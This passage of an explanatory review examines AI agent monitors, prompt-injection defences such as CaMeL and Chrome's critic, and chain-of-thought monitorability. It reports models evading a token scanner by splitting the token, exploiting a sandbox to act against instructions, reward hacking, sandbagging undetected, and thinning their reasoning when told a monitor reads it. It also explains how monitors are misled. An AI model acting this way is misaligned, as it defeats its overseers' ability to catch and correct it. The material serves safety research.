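Estimates differ on how much this reduces task completion. The review *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but reruns on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with prompt injections, showed a large loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL succeeded in 18 of 48 runs of the banking tasks (37.5%) with its policies switched on, about half its level with them off. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which covers the full benchmark, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29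 of 97 tasks without attacks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. Both sets of reruns come from papers that promote a rival design, and *SecureClaw* tested an adapted version of CaMeL, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

Strict labels can block legitimate work because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is genuine. The account number in the payment to Halden Print comes from an invoice, which is untrusted, so a policy that accepts only trusted account numbers would refuse the payment even if the invoice were genuine. Garby and colleagues let their own agent's plan mark a particular value as trusted, which allowed the agent to complete tasks like this one. Attacks then succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file.

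Planning in advance is even harder when an agent works on a screen, because it cannot know what will appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for every situation it could foresee. These plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo. The isolated agent kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when it needed only one success in five attempts at each task, but only 28.4% on a single attempt. Those figures leave out CaMeL's data policies. False information from a page could also still steer the agent into the wrong branch.

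Google isolated only Chrome's critic, and the planning model still reads pages as it chooses each action. Chrome therefore avoids the drawbacks of planning without seeing the pages, but it gives up CaMeL's guarantee that an injected step is impossible. It relies instead on a model to recognise such a step from its description.

### What counts as metadata

According to Parker, the critic sees only metadata and no "unfiltered untrustworthy web content", so nobody can poison it "directly from the web". Berschadski repeated in *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) that the critic analyses only the metadata of a proposed action. Neither post lists the metadata fields. Parker's wording doesn't rule out the critic seeing filtered page text or being influenced indirectly.

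Some such influence is hard to avoid. A monitor can judge much of a command to send an email from the command alone, because it includes the recipient and the text. But Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that spot on the screen. Claude Code's permission check also never receives tool results, but it can read the full command. To make a click intelligible, Chrome has to describe what the agent is clicking, which is part of the page.

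Suppose a user asks for a plain navy T-shirt in size M, under €25, in her basket. The agent finds a product page on an invented shop and proposes to click a button. A designer might describe the click with some or all of these fields:

| Possible field | Value in the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Click | The planning model |
| Site | shop.example | The browser establishes it from the connection |
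| Rest of the page address | /t-shirts/navy-m | The shop |
| Button label | "Add to basket" | Whoever put the button on the page |
| Destination of the request | shop.example/basket/add | The page's code sets it and the browser resolves it |
| Product and price | "Navy T-shirt, M, €19" | The page |
| Summary of the action | "Adds the requested shirt" | The planning model, after reading the page |

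The description D is a function of the action A and the page P, written D = d(A, P). By the derivation in section 1, the critic's verdict is independent of the page once D and the user's goal are fixed. But if d copies the button's label, someone who controls the page can change the description, and so the framing, without changing the action. If d uses only the operation and the destination, the description changes only when one of them does.

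*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about approval requests to human users. An attacker can write a control's label, so any safety check that trusts the label accepts the attacker's description of the action. The paper's system instead reads the destination site, recipient, amount and file from the element and form that the browser is about to use. It checks them again at execution, in case the page has changed since approval. In 24 test scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the system, depending on the model, and never with it. The agent completed 78% of the legitimate tasks.

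The page's author also chooses the destination but cannot easily misdescribe it, because the browser sends the request to the address in the field. Scripts weaken this protection, since a button can run code whose effect does not appear in any form or link.

A field that correctly names a page's site, such as "shop.example", can still be misleading about who made a button on that page. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, found a "Buy Now" button that an advertiser's script had placed in a site's own page. The browser attributes such a button to the site. Across 1,270 real home pages, this standard attribution missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed, including 92.2% of those that could submit a form.

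Iqbal's remedy is to record which script created or altered each element. This would miss a hostile customer review that the shop itself stores and delivers, because the method trusts whatever the site's own servers send. *SPIDES* (2026) points out that if the browser trusts everything from the shop, a hostile review can trigger a purchase, but if it distrusts everything, the user has to approve every consequential step. The paper concludes that only the site's operator can provide labels precise enough to separate the shop's own content from what its customers write.

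Another result from Iqbal gives some idea of how much injected attacks can still influence a model that sees only a narrow description. His agent's planning model handles one page element at a time. It receives the user's request, that element's own text and attributes, and a log of earlier operations with the page's wording removed. In a search for paper towels, for example, its input shows that the agent typed into a field two elements back in the same form, and that the current element is a button labelled "Search". Injected attacks got past this model 12.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for one that read pages in the conventional way. A successful attack could at most produce a request for the user's consent, because separate software requires that consent before any action on third-party content.

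The restriction disrupted 3.7% of tasks. Iqbal was testing a model that plans, so the rates do not apply directly to a model that only approves or rejects, but they suggest that a single element's text can sometimes be persuasive on its own.

The riskiest field in the table is the planning model's summary, which resembles the covering note in the payment example. A hostile page that has manipulated the planning model could influence the critic through that summary. Google's posts do not make clear whether Chrome passes one to the critic.

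### Whether it is the right shirt

Removing the page's wording, however, leaves the critic with too little information. If it receives only the operation, the site and the destination, it cannot distinguish adding the navy shirt from adding the black one, because many shops use the same "Add to basket" button for every product. It also cannot check whether the agent selected size M, whether the price excludes delivery, or whether gift wrapping is ticked by default.

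Giving the critic the product's name and price would help it catch honest mistakes. But both come from the page, so a dishonest seller could describe the black shirt as navy. A product number in the request would be more reliable, though the critic would need a trustworthy catalogue to interpret it. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context, but argues that approving or rejecting an action is simpler than planning one. That is true when an action obviously departs from the goal. For example, if the request is to add a shirt, the critic can reject opening the user's webmail without knowing any product details.

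The critic checks whether an action serves the user's goal, but an action can do that without the user having authorised it. For example, the agent might open an account with the shop to get a discount, or add a pair of socks to qualify for free delivery. Claude Code's classifier made a similar mistake when it accepted a force-push as part of cleaning up a pull request. Chrome relies largely on separate confirmations to authorise serious steps. The agent asks the user before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before it completes a purchase or sends a message, so a user with the wrong shirt in her basket has a chance to notice before paying.

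### Limits on sites

Google also limits where the agent can act. For each task, Chrome's design sorts the relevant web origins (roughly, site addresses without the particular page) into two sets, read-only and read-writable. The agent may read content from both, but may click and type only on read-writable origins. The planning model does not receive content from embedded frames, such as advertisements, whose origins are in neither set. Information can pass only from origins the agent may read to origins where it may write, which limits how much a compromised agent could leak.

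A gating function chooses the sets without reading web content. Before the planning model visits a new origin, a variant of the critic judges whether that origin is relevant. Chrome also allows a web address that the model composed itself only if it is a known public address, because an invented one could contain private information.

The first version tracked only the read-writable set. In the shirt example, even that would keep the agent from typing into the user's webmail. It would not protect against a deceptive button on the shop's own page, because the button would pass any test based on origin.

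### No published error rates

Neither of Google's posts gives a false negative or false positive rate for the critic. Parker says that automated systems generate malicious test sites and that engineers use the attack success rate to assess each change to Chrome, but does not publish the rate. Even if published, it would reflect all of Chrome's defences together, because Chrome also scans each page for prompt injections and a failed attack may never have reached the critic. To measure the critic itself, Google would have to give it harmful and harmless proposals directly and count its mistakes on each kind, as Anthropic did for its classifier.

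## OpenAI's monitors and graders, which treat the agent's reasoning differently

OpenAI's monitors see the user's request, the agent's actions, the tool results and the chain of thought, which is far more than Claude Code's classifier or Chrome's critic receives. But when OpenAI trains a model, it tries to keep the chain of thought from the graders, the models that score the agent's work. Both choices help make the reasoning useful as evidence of what the agent is doing.

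### Monitors that read the whole session

OpenAI's employees use coding agents, and a monitor built with GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session after it ends (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor reads the agent's tool use and its reasoning. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. Tarre reports that in five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity but none at the highest level. Those counts are hard to interpret without a miss rate, because a monitor that overlooked the worst cases would also raise no alerts about them.

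This monitor addresses a broader question than the permission check does. Suppose the payment agent drafts the transfer to Halden Print with one wrong digit in the account number. To check whether Ruiz approved that account, a monitor only needs to compare two numbers. The company may also want to know whether the agent misread the number or changed it on purpose, and the drafted transfer is the same in both cases. The action is not sufficient, in the sense of section 1, to answer that question, but the chain of thought may contain the missing evidence.

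The consequences of a mistake differ too. A review after the session cannot stop the transfer, but a false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time and doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

### What a sequence of actions shows

OpenAI later added a monitor that can intervene while the agent is working. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that the company did so because a model designed to work alone for very long periods had begun to get around its restrictions. OpenAI had given some employees access to the model and paused that access after this happened.

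In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token. Handling two pieces of text is ordinary programming, but the session record shows that these pieces form a token that the scanner had already blocked.

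The payment agent could do something similar. Suppose the company requires a second signature on transfers above €10,000, and the bank's software blocks the €18,400 transfer because it has only one. The agent could then draft two transfers of €9,200, each within the limit. A monitor that examines each action separately computes g(a₁) and g(a₂), so no choice of g lets it take the pair or the earlier block into account.

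An earlier instruction can also make an otherwise normal action unauthorised. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of a public benchmark only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in) and opened the pull request. Anyone looking only at the pull request would have found nothing unusual, because participants normally submit results that way.

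A monitor could notice all of this from the instructions, the tool calls and the refusals, without seeing the agent's reasoning or any of its other prose. In the token case, though, the model said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was circumventing the scanner, which left little doubt about its intent.

OpenAI's new monitor reads the whole trajectory, the record of everything the agent has done so far. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

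The post gives no counts, and the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replays. The published misses also include an agent that tried, without a good reason, to log in to other employees' computing resources. The attempt failed, which may be why OpenAI rated the incident as minor. The monitor had the whole trajectory but still missed the ownership problem.

In August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring again. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and evaluation in which models used tools. In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the tool actions, any available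 reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models under review.

### The evidence for reading the reasoning

OpenAI's preference for full records goes back to experiments by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which the company summarised in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). The researchers were training an agent on coding tasks in which it had to make a program pass its tests. The agent often found ways to cheat, such as making the software skip the tests. Two versions of a GPT-4o monitor looked for cheating. One read only the agent's actions, while the other also read its chain of thought.

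The monitor that read the chain of thought was far more effective, and the action monitor caught hardly anything that the other missed. The agent often stated its plan outright in its reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". The researchers expected the chain-of-thought monitor's advantage to grow as agents' work became more complex, since a deliberate bug is hard to find in 10,000 lines of new code.

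By contrast, in Anthropic's comparison for Claude Code, the classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. The two findings are compatible because the monitors had different tasks. Baker's monitor was meant to detect an intention to cheat, which the agent openly stated. Anthropic's classifier has to determine what the user authorised, and an overeager agent may sincerely write that the user has agreed when the user has not.

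OpenAI followed up with a broader set of tests in December 2025. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The 13 evaluations use three methods:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the agent's environment, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
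- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the agent took.
- In an outcome test, the researchers can measure a property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated, and the monitor has to predict it.

OpenAI combines the share of positive cases that the monitor detects (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of negative cases that it correctly clears (the true negative rate, TNR) in a score called g-mean². The name refers to the square of their geometric mean, which is simply their product:

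g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

A monitor that detects 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the honest work. Flagging cases at random with probability q scores q(1 − q), which can reach 0.25, so a score at or below 0.25 does not by itself show that a monitor can distinguish cheating from honest work.

In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought was substantially more effective than reading only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning generally made the agent easier to monitor. Exceptions included a test of whether models reason openly about telling users what they want to hear, where monitorability was very low. OpenAI also warns that the tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests.

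The researchers also tried asking the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". This helped the monitor most when it could read the agent's reasoning about the question, and less when it received only the answer. This matters for input restriction because a designer who wants to remove the agent's prose might treat its private reasoning the same way as its explanations to others. The covering note on a payment is like the answer, since the agent writes both for a reader.

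A monitor can receive filtered extracts instead of the full record or the actions alone. In experiments published in January 2026, monitors did better with filtered extracts than with full records in most of the settings tested, and actions alone were never the best input.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

All this evidence depends on the agent writing down the relevant part of its reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's monitorability "has decreased" relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for three kinds of monitor, all of which also received the task input.

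| Monitor | What it reads besides the task input | Astra's average score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Chain of thought | Lower at most reasoning lengths |
| Actions only | Tool calls, tool results and outputs | Higher |
| Full context | Chain of thought, tool calls and outputs | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of which are empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closes when OpenAI compares longer chains of similar length, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them in a way that seemed unrelated to the change. A monitor reading that reasoning would have trouble detecting the influence.

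The higher score for actions is only partly encouraging. In two tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged more openly what had influenced them. In another, where the testers had asked Astra to misbehave secretly, the monitor caught it more often because it hid the misconduct less skilfully. OpenAI attributes some of the other differences to errors by the monitor.

Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI tests this with harmless instructions, such as avoiding certain words while reasoning. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of this ability as reassuring. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to mislead a monitor.

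One experiment came close to testing that. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, and in some runs also told it that a monitor would read only its reasoning. The monitor caught every successful attack when Astra wasn't told this. When Astra was told, it wrote much less reasoning, sometimes none, and the monitor caught substantially fewer successful attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to evade it. A monitor with full context still caught every attack. An agent's words may change if it knows a monitor reads them (Section 1), and here the main change was that Astra wrote less.

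A monitor with full context could also be misled by the agent's framing. In a sabotage test, Astra presented a forbidden change as a narrow, permitted test within its legitimate work, and the monitor failed to flag it. Such failures were rare, and their rate was close to zero for the specialised monitor that read the full trajectory.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, was much harder to catch. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a specialised monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, applied to the full trajectory, caught almost none from either model.

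For Sol, the specialised monitor found evidence of sandbagging in the reasoning. The production monitor missed it despite having the full trajectory. This does not prove that the extra material caused the miss, because the specialised monitor was also given a more precise question, which may have mattered more than the amount of information.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long, necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that complicated misconduct would still leave traces. But Astra can do more than Sol without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve about half of the mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol could solve about half of those that would take a person 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

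The cause of the decline is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same network layers repeatedly, alarmed several safety experts. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It is also fairly confident that graders did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought.

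### Why graders should not see the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader reads the chain of thought, the score can also reward reasoning that looks good. OpenAI therefore wants graders to judge the result without seeing the reasoning, which protects the reasoning from the grader's influence. Claude Code also withholds the agent's prose from its classifier, but it does so to protect the classifier.

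The standard equation for this kind of training makes the difference clearer. Let x be the task, c the chain of thought, y the actions and answer that follow it, and R the reward. The model π assigns probabilities to c and y, and training adjusts it in the direction

∇J = E[R × (∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, c))],

where J is the expected reward and E is an average over attempts. The first term changes how the model reasons, and the second changes what it does after reasoning. Both are multiplied by the same reward.

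Suppose an agent cheats on a coding task in two attempts that end with the same code. In one, its reasoning states that it will disable the tests, and in the other, its reasoning doesn't mention this. A grader that sees only the code gives both attempts a reward of 1, so training doesn't favour the silent one. If the grader also subtracts 0.5 for reasoning about cheating, the open attempt gets 0.5 and the silent one still gets 1. Training then favours both hiding the cheating and solving the task honestly, which also gets 1, but honest solutions may be harder to find.

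When Baker and colleagues penalised an agent for reasoning that triggered their monitor, the agent cheated less often and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor now missed almost all of the cheating that remained. The monitor in this experiment read only the chain of thought. In one published example, an agent emptied a test of its content, which a monitor reading the code could have noticed. The experiment therefore shows how training can make the reasoning unreliable as evidence, but it does not show that the cheating was undetectable by other means. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on chains of thought.

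Withholding the reasoning from the grader makes the reward independent of c once x and y are fixed, the same condition set out in section 1 for a monitor's verdict. Training still changes the reasoning, because the first term in the equation strengthens whatever reasoning tends to lead to a rewarded answer. This can even help a monitor, because it favours reasoning that the model actually uses.

Other pressures can damage the reasoning even when no grader reads it. OpenAI points out that limits on time or length encourage models to reason less, and that a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that often lead to low rewards. A developer that monitors its training runs must also keep the monitor's alerts out of the reward. Otherwise the monitor becomes a grader, and the agent can learn to avoid writing whatever triggers it.

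### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had read chains of thought during training by mistake. It discovered this by running new detection software on past training runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, received an early draft of the disclosure and published an assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the assessment, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of training episodes.

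OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no difference in monitorability, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have added. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect. For example, if 0.1% of the affected trajectories mentioned a dangerous goal and the grader gave only those a lower score, that would be 0.015 × 0.001 of all trajectories, or 15 in a million (the review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model could learn not to mention such goals while its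 general monitorability score stayed the same.

Frontier training is so large that even fifteen in a million can amount to a lot of training. In OpenAI's experiments, comparable pressure did not change several properties of the reasoning. Redwood found these experiments convincing for the properties tested, but noted that rare mentions of dangerous goals might be affected differently. It estimated a chance of around 3% that the exposure had taught the models to suppress such mentions. Even if it had, Redwood thought the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to take a damaging action, so the main harm would be losing earlier evidence about the model's goals.

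Preventing these accidents would not solve the whole problem. Rewards for final outputs can also affect the reasoning, and new models sometimes learn from the outputs of older ones, so a flaw in one model's chain of thought could reach later models even if their graders never saw any reasoning. Redwood Research considers it plausible that these two influences matter more than the accidents.

### What the published monitoring figures leave out

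The experiments on Astra measure monitors under controlled conditions, but outsiders also need to know how well the monitoring systems in daily use perform. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) considers the public information about this inadequate. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines monitors that review transcripts after an agent has acted. OpenAI and Anthropic test these monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take.

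Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag such attacks, but not how many flagged transcripts reach a person. Later filters can discard them. If a monitor flags 90 of 100 attacks, the published rate would be 90%. But if a second filter keeps 70% of those and reviewers escalate 80% of what they receive, only about 50 attacks would lead to a response.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misconduct. Anthropic's test set of overeager actions has the same limitation.

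GovAI asks companies to publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks them to publish the delay between an attack and its detection, and to use synthetic attacks that resemble real ones. OpenAI has since described some of its monitoring in more detail. For example, it now requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity. OpenAI could therefore meet this target even if an attack went unnoticed for a week.

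## Reviewers told what to expect or shown their own work

A controlled experiment can show how one factor influences a reviewer by keeping the item under review fixed and changing only its context. Neither Anthropic's comparison of classifier inputs nor OpenAI's comparison of two sandbagging monitors isolates a single influence in this way. Most controlled experiments of this kind use code, because researchers can compare a program that has a known security flaw with the later version in which its developers fixed it.

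### Code described as secure

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had patched one. The median patch changed only five lines. Each model reviewed every file under five prompts that set the same task. One was neutral, two hinted or asserted that the code had a flaw, and two hinted or asserted that it was secure. The table compares the neutral prompt with the firm assertion that the code was secure.

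| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, told secure | Patched files flagged, neutral | Patched files flagged, told secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
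| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

Every model caught fewer vulnerable files when told that the code was secure, although the drop for Claude Opus 4.5 was not statistically significant. A hint that the code was secure changed the catch rate by less than 2 percentage points for four of the six models.

False alarms fell even more than catches did. Informedness, the share of vulnerable files caught minus the share of patched files flagged, therefore rose for every model, from 1.7 points to 20.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the neutral prompt, the models flagged almost everything, so they could barely separate vulnerable files from patched ones. The assertion made them flag less often, which is dangerous in a monitor meant to stop bad code, but the figures do not show that it made them worse at telling the two kinds of file apart.

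The researchers also checked the reasons the models gave. Of 240 flags on patched files, about a quarter pointed to a genuine bug other than the one in the study, so the true false alarm rates are lower than the table suggests. Many flags on vulnerable files also missed the actual flaw. Only 54.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's flags named it under the neutral prompt, and 61.5% did when the prompt called the code secure. Multiplying these shares by the catch rates shows that Opus found the flaw in about 52% of vulnerable files under the neutral prompt and 55% when told the code was secure. For Sonnet, the figures are 41% and 44%. Calling the code secure therefore mainly removed flags these two models had raised for the wrong reason. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, found the flaw in only 8 of the 247 files when told they were secure.

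In a separate test on working review tools, removing misleading descriptions, commit messages and comments restored detection in every case where the tool had rejected the same code without that text.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found a similar pattern when they tested eight models on 435 vulnerable and 435 benign functions written in C or C++. They changed only the prompt text around the code, which reported that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" in one version and "VULNERABLE" in another. With the "VULNERABLE" label, Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate on vulnerable functions rose by 28.1 percentage points, but its false-alarm rate on benign ones rose by 32.4. For LLaMA 3.3 the increases were 40.9 and 44.6 points. For GPT 5.2 both rates fell, by 9.3 and 10.9 points.

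The models' catch rate on these functions was also lower, by 25.4 points on average, when the prompt mentioned that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly than when the prompt was neutral. A warning that a missed flaw could cause a security breach left the rate almost unchanged.

Naming a senior or a junior author strongly affected some models but hardly changed Claude's average catch rate. Claude still missed 12 vulnerabilities only under the senior author's name and 15 only under the junior author's. A small change in the average can therefore hide influences that cancel out. The differences may also be chance, since a model may change some verdicts when it receives an identical prompt twice. A tester needs to run the same prompt repeatedly to distinguish influence from chance.

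### Whether a description is evidence

A rival explanation for all of this is that descriptions carry real information, which a sensible reviewer should use. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. Developers valued descriptions for stating the purpose of a change and explaining the code, and wrote them more often for complex changes. This suggests that real descriptions are more than a formality.

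Probability theory says how much weight a description deserves. If E is the code and D the description, then

P(flaw | E, D) / P(no flaw | E, D) = [P(flaw | E) / P(no flaw | E)] × [P(D | flaw, E) / P(D | no flaw, E)].

Suppose a reviewer is undecided after reading the code, so the odds of a flaw are 1 to 1. According to the description, the change passed an automated check, which passes 90% of sound changes and 45% of flawed ones. The last ratio is then 45/90, or 0.5, so the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to 33%, and the reviewer is right to be more lenient. But if an agent attaches the same sentence to everything it submits, the last ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 50%.

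Shahriar and colleagues attached their labels to vulnerable and benign code alike, so the labels carried no information, but the models had no way of knowing this. A rational reviewer who believed the label "SAFE" would flag less code of both kinds, which is roughly what most of the models did. The near-equal shifts in catches and false alarms are therefore compatible with the rival explanation. Two other results fit it less well. The first involved a reminder that false alarms delay work, which is not evidence about the code, though a reviewer might take it as an instruction to be less strict. The second came from a simulated attack that used forged descriptions and scan reports, where telling the models to ignore everything except the code did not solve the problem.

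Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested the rival explanation more directly by comparing true and false notes about the same lines of code. Their software lists the safety checks that protect each sensitive operation in a function, and they altered some of these notes. A false assurance listed a missing check as present in a vulnerable function, and a false alarm listed a check as missing from a fixed one. The reviewing model also received the function, so it could look for the check. The study covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, eleven model configurations and 16,572 reviews.

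False assurances lowered the catch rate by 11 points for the main model, deepseek-chat, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on fixed functions and often raised it, because the model searched for the check and found it. Models were much less likely to search after reading an assurance.

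A general change in willingness to flag cannot explain this asymmetry, because it would have moved verdicts by similar amounts in both directions. Experience might explain part of it, since real analysis tools are notorious for false alarms and a reviewer could reasonably doubt alarms more. But true notes improved accuracy by only 2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, while trusting incorrect notes reduced it considerably, even though the models had the code they needed to check them.

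To rule out the rival explanation, a study has to hold fixed the item, the task instructions, the stated consequences of mistakes, and the apparent source, length and format of the description. It can then either change only the wording, keeping every factual claim the same, or match each false claim with a true claim about the same fact, as Liu and Gao did. It should attach the descriptions to good and bad items equally often and tell the reviewer so, because otherwise the reviewer doesn't know that the last ratio in the equation is 1. It also needs both good and bad items, since with only bad ones, researchers cannot tell whether a description misled the reviewer or the reviewer became more lenient.

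Liu and Gao also tried to reduce the models' trust in false notes. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify worked at first but failed on new data. They also used a separate model call to check each note against the code, then showed the reviewer which notes had failed. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs. For a second model the gain was half as large and not significant. This remedy requires something to check the claim against, such as the function itself, and a drafted payment doesn't show whether Ruiz approved it.

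Withholding too much can also keep a reviewer from noticing problems. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model reviewing another model's answer flagged it only after receiving the three source passages. Unlike a note calling the answer correct, those passages were evidence about the answer.

### Actions in the model's own earlier turn

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to see whether a model judges an action differently when it appears in the model's own turn of a conversation instead of the user's. In the baseline, the user's turn in a new conversation presented an action, such as a code patch, and asked the model to rate it. In a second version, the same patch appeared in the model's previous turn. In a third, the model wrote and rated a patch within a single response.

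In the test of code correctness, the researchers determined whether each patch worked by running the project's own tests. They scored the models' ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same turn. At 0.89, the ratings put a working and a failing patch in the wrong order about 11% of the time, compared with 1% in the baseline. The models mostly raised their ratings of failing patches, so their judgement became less accurate as well as more generous. Because AUROC covers every approval threshold, it doesn't give separate rates for missed failures and false alarms.

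Another test used patches into which a prompt injection had introduced a security flaw. In one setting, the monitor was five times more likely to approve such a patch when it appeared to be the monitor's own work. Every patch was insecure, so the test could not measure a false alarm rate. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it appeared to have disclosed the document itself. Drops like this were 5 to 10 times more common than changes in the opposite direction.

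Simply telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, typically less than half a point on the ten-point scale. This counts against the idea that the model was using authorship as evidence of quality, because the statement also tells the model that it is the author. The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when the researchers placed another model's patch in the earlier turn, so it seems to require both that the text appear in that turn and that the model really wrote it. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other models could therefore miss the bias.

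*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when a user presented them. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. Forcing a model to continue with a word such as "But" led it to correct some of these errors, which suggests that it could already recognise them.

Input restriction removes the earlier turn by moving the action into a new conversation. This was enough in the code-correctness test, where models rating their own patches in a new conversation produced the baseline AUROC of 0.99. Developers may still be tempted to ask for the rating as a follow-up question, because reusing a conversation the system has already processed takes less compute.

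### The same conversation or a fresh one

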